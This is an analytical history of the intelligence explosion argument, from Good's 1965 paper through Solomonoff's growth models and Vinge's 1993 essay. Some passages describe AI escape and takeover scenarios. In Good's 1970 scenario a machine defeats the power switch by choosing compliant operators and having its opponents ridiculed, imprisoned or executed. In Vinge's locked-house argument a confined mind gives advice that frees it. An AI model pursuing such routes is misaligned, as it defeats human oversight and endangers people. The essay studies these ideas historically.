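# The ultraintelligent machine argument since 1965: one self-improving machine or a whole economy

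## What it means to say that one machine improves itself

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which capable minds build more capable minds, which then do the same. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every kind of intellectual work, would also be better at designing machines, and so could design an even better one. Each new machine could repeat the step until human intelligence was left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

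Three later writers developed the idea differently. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used the word "singularity" for the moment when minds greater than human begin to drive progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit intended to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expects machines to speed up growth enormously, but across a whole economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* over whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

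In the most familiar version of the argument, one machine improves its own program, the improved program finds changes that the old one missed, and before long nothing else on Earth can compete with it. In other versions, research groups, chip makers and eventually the whole economy speed up together. It is hard to say how far these versions disagree, because "one machine" can mean four different things.

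### Four meanings of "one machine"

A reader can put these questions to any text in the tradition:

1. Is one machine the first to pass the threshold?
2. Does that machine rewrite itself, or does it design other machines?
3. Does one project keep most of the gains?
4. Does one agent end up in control?

An author may say yes to one of them and no to the rest, or may never have considered the rest.

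To call a machine the first is a very weak claim, because barring a tie, something has to be first, and it may not stay ahead for long. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one that June. Good set the threshold for ultraintelligence at surpassing people in everything. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought this was far more than the argument requires, since a machine could be very good at computer science, and so at building AI, while still being poor at manipulating people. If he is right, the intelligence explosion would already be under way before the first ultraintelligent machine was built.

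A machine could improve itself by rewriting its own code, but Chalmers (2010) described a different mechanism when he restated Good's reasoning in *The Singularity*. People design a machine more intelligent than themselves. Because that machine can design better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself, and the next machine can do the same. No machine in this sequence changes itself. The second machine could run in another building, belong to another company or have different aims from its designer, and the designer might decline to build it. A program that edits its own code, by contrast, already contains whatever it gains.

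In practice people use "self-improvement" for both, and for much else. Yudkowsky deliberately kept the term loose enough to cover an AI "or AI population" that rewrites its code, writes a successor, writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. That is sensible if the only question is whether problem-solving ability goes up. But a machine that has to build a chip factory first also needs suppliers, construction crews and several years, and "itself" then includes a fair part of an industry. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, classifies the possibilities by how much of that industry is involved. Better software alone might sustain the acceleration, or it might also require better chip technology, or both of these and expanded chip production.

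Whether one project keeps the gains depends on who owns them and how far they spread to others. A project is a laboratory, a company or a government programme, and it may run a single program or ten thousand copies. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and noted that the event might also be local or global. A local singularity is a leap by one entity or small group, while a global one is a broad change in the whole economy. Because the local kind includes small groups, it covers a firm whose many machines together advance far ahead of the rest of the world, even if no single machine does so alone.

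Control is a political claim, and it can be true or false independently of the others. A "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A world government with no AI would qualify. Conversely, a company could keep every gain from its machines and still obey the courts. Yudkowsky sketched an extreme local scenario that ends in a singleton, with few projects, secret research and one AI able to shut down its competitors, but he noted that these conditions might not occur together.

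Grammar is a poor guide to which of these an author means, because English also uses the singular for whole classes of thing, as in "the car emptied the high street". But Yudkowsky explained that he usually wrote of one thing exploding mostly because he expected large returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning that a system that uses its present ability to improve itself gets a lot of further improvement back. Even so, he wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" rather than "agents" to include well-coordinated groups.

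*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, people closely joined to computers, and biologically improved human brains. Only the first is plainly a machine on its own. Vinge expected people to lose control of events, which could happen without any one agent gaining control.

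### Growth rates, doubling times and infinity

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast things grow. The world economy makes a convenient baseline. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026. At a steady 3% a year, 100 units of output become 103 after one year and about 106.1 after two, and they pass 200 after about 23 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time.)

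Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and it has a constant doubling time. If 100 becomes 200 in 23 years, it becomes 400 in 46 and 800 in 69. Yudkowsky pointed out that in ordinary speech "exponential" has wrongly come to mean "very fast". He cited an estimate that productivity in developed countries grew by about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 93 years. An exponential curve, however steep, also never reaches infinity on any date.

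The length of each cycle matters as much as the gain per cycle. Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out immediately, the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by editing its software could improve much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if each cycle brought the same gain.

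Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that needs two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, where every successor can do the same. The second design then takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, about a day and a half of the four years remains, and the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

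The explosion in this example comes almost entirely from the increase in speed. Chalmers treats the "speed explosion" and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and the arithmetic supports this. Without the doubling of speed, each generation would take the full two years. Intelligence would still rise by 10% each time without limit, but it would take more than 14 years to double. This is recursive improvement of the kind Good described, though few people would call it an explosion.

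Sandberg covers the different cases with the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge or capability, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant and φ measures how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more. How growth proceeds depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1. In the table, X starts at 1 and g is 0.03 a year, so all three cases begin by growing at 3% a year.

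| Exponent φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 27.6 years | 39.1 years | 55.2 years | Growth goes on, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | Exponential growth, finite at every date |
| 2 | 16.7 years | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | X reaches infinity after 33.3 years |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop his sequence of machines, though perhaps only far above the human level. Some economists have gone further and rejected any growth equation with an infinity in it. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because an equation can describe growth well for a long time before other factors take over near the end.

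Something like that has happened with people instead of machines. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula under which world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026). But the formula was serious, and *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk 2026) recounts that the three fitted it to 24 historical estimates. Under the formula, population doubles in about 30 years as of 1960, in five years by 2016 and in six months by the end of 2025, so each doubling takes roughly half of the time remaining.

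The formula worked well for three decades and began to fail around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed. On the predicted day, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Cohen says the formula failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This only partly supports Sandberg's defence of such equations, because the regime did change before the predicted infinity, but to slower growth. An accelerating curve that fits two thousand years of data is decent evidence that a feedback loop exists, but poor evidence that it will continue.

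The speed of growth strongly affects who keeps the gains. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential path, with one six months ahead. The leader is 1.5% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every 23 years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Both figures assume that the rival copies nothing, and fast growth does not by itself make copying harder.

### Smarter minds and faster economies

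An intelligence explosion concerns how able minds become, while an economic speed-up concerns how quickly output or technology doubles. Yudkowsky warned on the first page of his paper against treating the two as the same thesis, and some worked-out models show a speed-up in which no mind gets any smarter.

One model that Sandberg reviews comes from the economist Michael Kremer. Larger populations contain more people who have ideas, the ideas raise production, and the extra production feeds a larger population. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own square (the bottom row of the table) and reaches infinity in finite time, even though human brains stay the same. Hanson's 1998 model does include machines, in the form of computers running emulations of scanned human brains, and Yudkowsky reports that its world economy doubles within months. He adds that the model contains no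 agent smarter than an existing human, so it does not address whether such an agent could invent a smarter one.

Vinge had made much the same distinction twenty years earlier. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

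The two claims can both be true. A richer economy can pay for more chips and more AI research, and smarter machines would raise output. In an essay that MIRI (2007) published, Yudkowsky held that modest versions of the claims support each other, because technological change feeds on itself and minds that improve minds would add another feedback loop. The ambitious versions conflict, because anyone who extends today's smooth trends to 2099 is assuming that progress will not suddenly speed up once smarter-than-human machines take over the research.

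Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion but was inclined to doubt that growth would run away if human brains stayed the same. Without a change in brains, he thought, technology might plausibly change the world about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it had between 1900 and 2000.

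## Good's 1965 paper and what it argued

Good was not the first to suggest that technology might get beyond human control. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which together seemed to be leading to a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge later quoted this passage, which became famous. It is about technology in general and everyone's way of life, and doesn't mention a machine. Of the ideas before Good's paper, it comes closest to an economy-wide account, though it is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann and offers no mechanism.

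Von Neumann did describe a mechanism in a different context. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the forum writer lukeprog (2012) quotes lectures from December 1949 in which von Neumann considered automata that build other automata. He thought that automata below a critical size can build only things simpler than themselves, but that above this size the process "can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others that are more complex and have greater potential. This is most of Good's argument, with complexity in place of intelligence. However, von Neumann's passage concerns a growing population of machines, none of which alters itself.

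The mathematician Alan Turing raised the question of control in 1951. He was one of five leading figures in British computing who gave talks on the BBC that May and June (Jones, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In a passage quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing warned that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. In another text from 1951, quoted by lukeprog, he thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect "the machines to take control". Both times he wrote of machines in the plural, and he expected them to improve by learning. He did not describe them designing better machines in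 either passage.

Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where the two talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. It is unclear how much of the argument came from those conversations, since the 1965 paper's bibliography lists nothing by Turing, von Neumann or Ulam. On the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) cites three of Good's own works. Reference 22 is a 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, another of the BBC speakers. Reference 34 is a lecture Good gave at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, and reference 44 is a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence in *The Scientist Speculates*, which he co-edited.

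The IBM lecture already contains the explosion. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, dealt mostly with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to tell patterns apart, and came to the explosion only at the very end. Once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of say $100 million, people can set it to design "an even better machine", and an explosion "will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people. (Barrat dates the birth of the idea to talks that Good gave in 1962, which is nearly four years too late.)

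Good also had a reason to expect the change to be sudden. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no machine worth much to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". This could happen without machines designing machines, as long as factories could build more machines of the size that first proved useful. Good valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1988.

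The chapter in *The Scientist Speculates* is about a whole society of machines. In the lines Barrat quotes, Good imagined "main machines" that design low-grade robots. The robots cause unemployment, the end of disease causes overpopulation, and the machines have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence has created.

### The argument in five steps

Good based the 1965 paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly a year later. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph near the start:

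1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

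The paragraph is conditional and leaves open whether anyone will ever build such a machine. At the end of the paper, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was.

Good's wording moves from singular to plural and back. "An ultraintelligent machine" designs "even better machines", then "the first ultraintelligent machine" is the last invention and "the machine" must be docile. The singular at the end refers to the first machine and leaves open how many follow. On the paper's opening page, the designers are also plural: "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines". If anything, Good's wording had become more plural since the IBM lecture, where the good enough machine designed "an even better machine".

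In the paragraph, one machine designs others and none rewrites itself, and Chalmers kept to this in his restatement. The next paragraph of the paper does describe a machine that improves itself. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this no great obstacle, because such a machine could add to its equipment and so "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". Good therefore introduces self-improvement as a way round a reluctant designer. The machine improves gradually by getting more hardware, which somebody else presumably has to make.

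The IBM lecture comes closer to the later idea of a system that gets better at improving itself. Good defined an organisation as learning if it changes its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. Its method of making these changes is also a procedure, of "type II", and can itself improve with experience, "and so on". All of this could happen inside one machine. But Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the human cortex, and did not include it in his account of the explosion a few pages later.

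### What each step needs

Step 3, in which a machine designs better ones, requires only that one ultraintelligent machine exists. The step has a gap, because Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time, while the first such machine will be built by many people with factories and libraries. A machine could be better at design than any one of its designers but worse than all of them together. "Far surpass" might mean surpassing the whole group, in which case the machine could design better machines alone. Otherwise it would have to work with the people who built it, or there would have to be many copies of it.

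The explosion in step 4 requires much more than the ability to design a better machine, but Good went from "could design" to an explosion in half a sentence. Somebody has to pay for and build each new design, and he expected the price of the first machine to be "exceedingly high". The gains from design work also must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Good's two premises are true in this case, and every machine can design a better one, as step 3 requires, but there is no explosion because none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

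Even a steady 10% gain per generation adds up slowly unless the generations are short or keep getting shorter. Good gave no argument about the size of the gains or the length of the generations, so his "unquestionably" is much too strong. Yudkowsky later treated Good's paragraph as raising this question of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Part of step 4 is true by definition. A machine that far surpasses everyone at everything has already left human intelligence far behind, before it has designed anything.

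Something similar applies to the "last invention" in step 5. The first ultraintelligent machine would be a better inventor than any human even if it never designed a successor. But one machine can work on only so many problems at once, and if it were expensive, many problems would have to wait. People could stop inventing only when machines could do all the inventing needed, which would take a very fast machine or many machines. Good's summary at the end of the paper gives the explosion as the reason nobody need invent anything more, which is the better version of the claim. It also makes the conclusion depend less on the first machine than the famous sentence suggests.

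None of the five steps requires the gains to stay in one place. The first ultraintelligent machine could belong to a university that publishes every design the machine produces, and forty companies in ten countries could build from those designs. Each new machine would design better ones, and those designs would circulate too. If returns hold up, this would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. His argument is equally consistent with an explosion inside a single secretive laboratory, though the shared one might well go faster.

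Good's proviso is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, so it has to be cooperative before anyone knows how to make it so. Its advice might be enough if there is only one machine, or one family of machines under one owner. If forty companies have machines, the advice of a docile first machine is useful only if it also works on the other machines and their owners follow it.

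### The value of a megakeynes

People who quote Good often leave out the proviso. For example, History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation at "ever make". Barrat complains that people omit both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He takes that sentence to mean that only better thinking could save people from the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. That reading is plausible for a paper drafted within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but Good barely defended the claim. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the problems they caused as well as those "created by microbes and men".

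Instead, Good discussed whether the machine would be worth the money. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His whole reply to Bowden depends on this estimate, but he did not say why doubling the cost should be enough.

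To put a value on an ultraintelligent machine, Good borrowed C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. The machine must by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested that a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £100,000 trillion, "might not be extravagant". He based the factor of a million on the chance that the machine would save the human race, not on a calculation, so anyone who doubts the paper's opening sentence has little reason to accept the figure.

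Good thought that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That implies ten billion neurons, the figure he had given for the brain in the IBM lecture. But he doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million. That was then worth $280 million, less than 0.3% of the simulation's cost. He joked that even this much might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

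Spending a millikeynes for a chance at a megakeynes breaks even if the chance of success is one in a billion, so on these figures almost any chance would justify the money. But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If a disaster of the same size is as likely as the benefit, the expected value is zero and no spending is justified. Good mentioned the sign in passing, then continued as if it were positive.

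Good estimated one machine's value "to the world". He did not ask who would own the machine or collect the benefit, so his figure in megakeynes would be the same whether the benefit went to one company or was spread over everyone alive. That difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to invest.

Until the first ultraintelligent machine was built, Good expected people and machines to do the best intellectual work together, in a "very close" partnership. His example was chess, where the machine is faster and more accurate at routine calculation and the human has more imagination. He thought that by about 1980 the feats of such partnerships would probably attract large grants for further development. His account therefore includes a feedback loop even before the first ultraintelligent machine exists, and that loop depends on human experts and the people who fund them.

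### A machine built like a brain

Most of the paper is about brains. The chapter on the machine's definition and value is about four pages long, while the one on groups of neurons is twenty. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at the same time, but he offered no blueprint for it.

Good reasoned that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and does far more in parallel than any computer of the 1960s. He thought computers would probably reach pulse rates about a million times as fast as the brain's, but he did not think this would make up for their lack of parallelism. He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use much of its capacity for redundancy, which a machine with reliable parts would not need.

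Good suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny short-range radios. Two neurons would be linked if the transmitter of one and the receiver of the other were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and would have an ordinary computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system at its "beck and call". Good's one machine is therefore a large installation with several quite different parts.

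This picture may help explain why his machines design others and do not rewrite themselves. If a machine's skill lies in an enormous number of connections tuned by experience, it has no program that it could simply open and edit. It can learn more, acquire more equipment or design a better successor, which are the three kinds of improvement that Good described. The radios never caught on, but he was right to bet on large artificial neural networks, which are the basis of today's leading AI systems.

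Good's theory of the brain modifies one by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that excite one another and so become active together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that several assemblies can share. An active assembly is what a person is thinking of at the moment. When it gives way to the next one, some of its subassemblies stay active for a few seconds and help determine which assembly becomes active later. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence is physically the set of subassemblies that it leaves active.

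Good believed that meaning exists to save space. He supposed, as a pure guess, that each idea can be expressed in a hundred ways. A brain that stored wordings would then need a hundred entries for each idea and 10,000 links (100 × 100) for each pair of ideas it associated, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one entry per idea and one link per pair. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings for the same reason.

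The argument for an explosion does not depend on any of this. If the subassembly theory is false, the first machine may be harder to build or may look quite different, but that would not affect whether the five steps are sound.

### What Good said later

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries. He also wanted somebody to start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligence. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

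The longest passage that lukeprog quotes from this paper is about the proposal to keep a hand on the power switch, which Turing had raised in 1951. Good thought it would fail. The machine could recommend who should operate it and suggest paying them well. It could pick older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. In this story a single machine does end up in charge, but it does so by manipulating and coercing people and doesn't need to become more intelligent.

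Elsewhere in the paper, Good wrote about many machines. He said that if people became extinct, "the society of machines" would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if the machines were not conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave such a world a value of zero. He put the value of many past human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, below zero.

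By 1982 Good was again writing about a single machine. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he said that philosophers had failed to settle the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, so one approach to building an ethical machine might be to produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. This has the same weakness as his earlier proviso that the machine be docile, because it depends on the machine cooperating before it has worked out what is right.

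His last known comment dates from 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award at 82. He wrote a short autobiography in the third person for the occasion, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, explained that it dated from the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought people could not prevent "the machines" from taking over because of international competition, and he compared people to lemmings.

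Barrat calls this a U-turn. Good did change his mind about which outcome was likelier, but he had already named extermination as a possibility in 1958 and had said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. The note is very short and gives only one reason, which is about many machines and many builders. A country that would rather wait cannot risk waiting if its rivals will not, and a docile first machine would be little help unless it could also stop everyone else from building another.

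## From Good to Vinge, 1965 to 1993

Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, calculated how long a runaway would take if it began with machines only about as able as a human researcher. It would need many such machines and a steady budget for buying more.

### A community of machine researchers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed seven milestones, from A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth, from which he dated modern AI. B would be a general theory of problem solving, C a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and D a machine that could read almost any English text and store what it learned. E would be a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in the areas it was designed for, such as mathematics and science. F would be "a machine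 with a capacity near that of the computer science community", and G a machine with many times that capacity.

Although Solomonoff wrote of "a machine" at Milestone F, he expected to reach it by making ten thousand copies of the Milestone E machine. Training the first would be very expensive, but transferring its memory to the next would cost little. He placed self-improvement at a much earlier stage, and attempts at it had gone badly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself.

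The equations start with the human community. Let c be the size of the whole community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly budget for machine researchers, in units where R = 1 would buy the equal of the human community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff made two assumptions:

- c′ = Rx. The community grows as fast as the budget can buy machines.
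- x′ = Acx. Computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. He set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double x every four years, which was the trend he saw in 1985.

More researchers make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers mean more researchers for the same money. Together the assumptions imply that Acc′ = Rx′, and therefore that A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). Substituting this into the first equation gives:

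c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

If the budget is zero, c stays at 1 however cheap computers become, but any budget above zero makes it rise. Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the other terms. A community twice as large then grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and c reaches infinity on a definite date, as in Chalmers's sequence of machines.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only about $100 million in 2025 if prices kept falling at the same rate. Spending $10 million a year from that point makes R = 0.1, and infinity arrives 11 years later, in 2036. On the way there, the equation gives these values:

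| Size of community (c) | Reached after | Time left before infinity | Computing per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 years | 11.0 years | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 years | 2.9 years | 14 |
| 8 | 9.6 years | 1.4 years | 56 |
| 100 | 10.9 years | 6 weeks | about 8,700 |

A hundredfold difference in spending changes the wait less than fivefold, because even a small budget buys more computing power as computers get cheaper. Ten times as much money shortens the wait to 4.5 years, and a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.4. (Solomonoff's printed figures are about a tenth of a year longer.)

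Solomonoff knew that infinities usually mean an equation has broken down, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold before that happened. This is a demanding assumption, because when c reaches 100, the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. People would have to design, make and install new hardware at that pace, and the equations don't account for manufacturing.

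The assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast is also doubtful. In 1998 Hanson objected to a similar argument by Yudkowsky. He did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the time computer speeds take to double, and he thought the previous half-century showed no such effect, though he had no figures available.

Even if doubling the number of researchers raised the rate of progress by only 41%, c would still reach infinity, but later. The result changes if progress also gets harder as it goes on. Suppose every doubling of x doubles the number of researchers needed to keep up the same percentage rate. With R = 0.1, the community would then settle into ordinary exponential growth and double about every five years.

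The model does not include separate projects. The variable x is a price, so anyone who buys a computer benefits from the research, regardless of who owns the machine researchers.

In an afterthought, however, Solomonoff favoured one big machine, writing that it was better to have two experts "in the same head" than in the same room. Two scientists who work more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, and much more if they communicate well, but speech carries only a little of what each of them knows. The parts of a single large machine would have fast and complete access to one another, so he thought multiplying its capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

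He had no measurements to support this. The benefit comes from the connections, so ten thousand separate machines that shared their contents just as freely would gain the same benefit. Whether to call them one machine would then be largely a matter of taste.

### Minds greater than human

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists an opinion column from the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduced the page and called it the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge predicted in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

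Vinge's 1993 essay began as a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and a slightly changed version ran in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, which mattered heavily to three of his four routes (computers, networks and human-computer interfaces). He saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence.

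Good had given no reason to think that each generation of machines would arrive faster than the last, but Vinge offered one by analogy. Animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection can work. People can try out a plan in their heads before acting, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would bring another jump of the same kind, and he saw no reason why they should not create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The analogy makes a single large jump believable, but it gives much less reason to expect the next jump to be quicker, since the next machine might also be harder to design.

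Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a person's that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would require a better kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso about docility, and added Good's forecast from the end of the paper. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His criticism of Good is mostly fair to the 1965 paper, which gave the danger only a few words, but less fair to Good's work as a whole. Good had mentioned extermination in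 1958 and in 1970 had described a machine that coerces its way to power, but Vinge cited neither text.

Vinge had set von Neumann's version aside as "normal progress", which he thought would eventually stop. If nobody could build superhuman minds, people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful machines and probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would be "an end of progress". So Vinge disagreed with an economy-wide account on substance as well as definition, because he thought an economy of ordinary human minds would run out of improvements it could manage.

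### The locked house

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or with rules, so that people could safely examine and use their results. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and argued that confinement would not work. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

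At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner can prepare the advice very carefully, but must then wait while the masters read it and act on it at their own speed. Escape therefore depends on the masters wanting the advice. They probably do, because they keep such a machine for its advice, and they could make themselves safer only by giving up some of its usefulness.

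Vinge argued that competition would undermine built-in rules, such as the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and people would choose the more able and more dangerous machine. He thought a ban would fail for the same reason. The economic, military and "even artistic" advantages of automation are so large that a ban would only ensure that somebody else developed the technology first.

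The story of the locked house requires only one captive mind, but the argument from competition requires several builders at similar stages. That argument is much weaker if one project is far ahead, since the leader could take the time to build the slower and safer machine. Anyone who expects a single runaway machine therefore can't simply use both arguments, though competition might still explain why the leader skipped precautions earlier, when its rivals were close.

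### Computers that amplify people

Vinge remarked that people who speak of creating superhuman intelligence "are usually imagining an AI project". He spent a long part of the essay on an alternative he called intelligence amplification, which covers computer networks and closer links between people and computers. He thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He wrote that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

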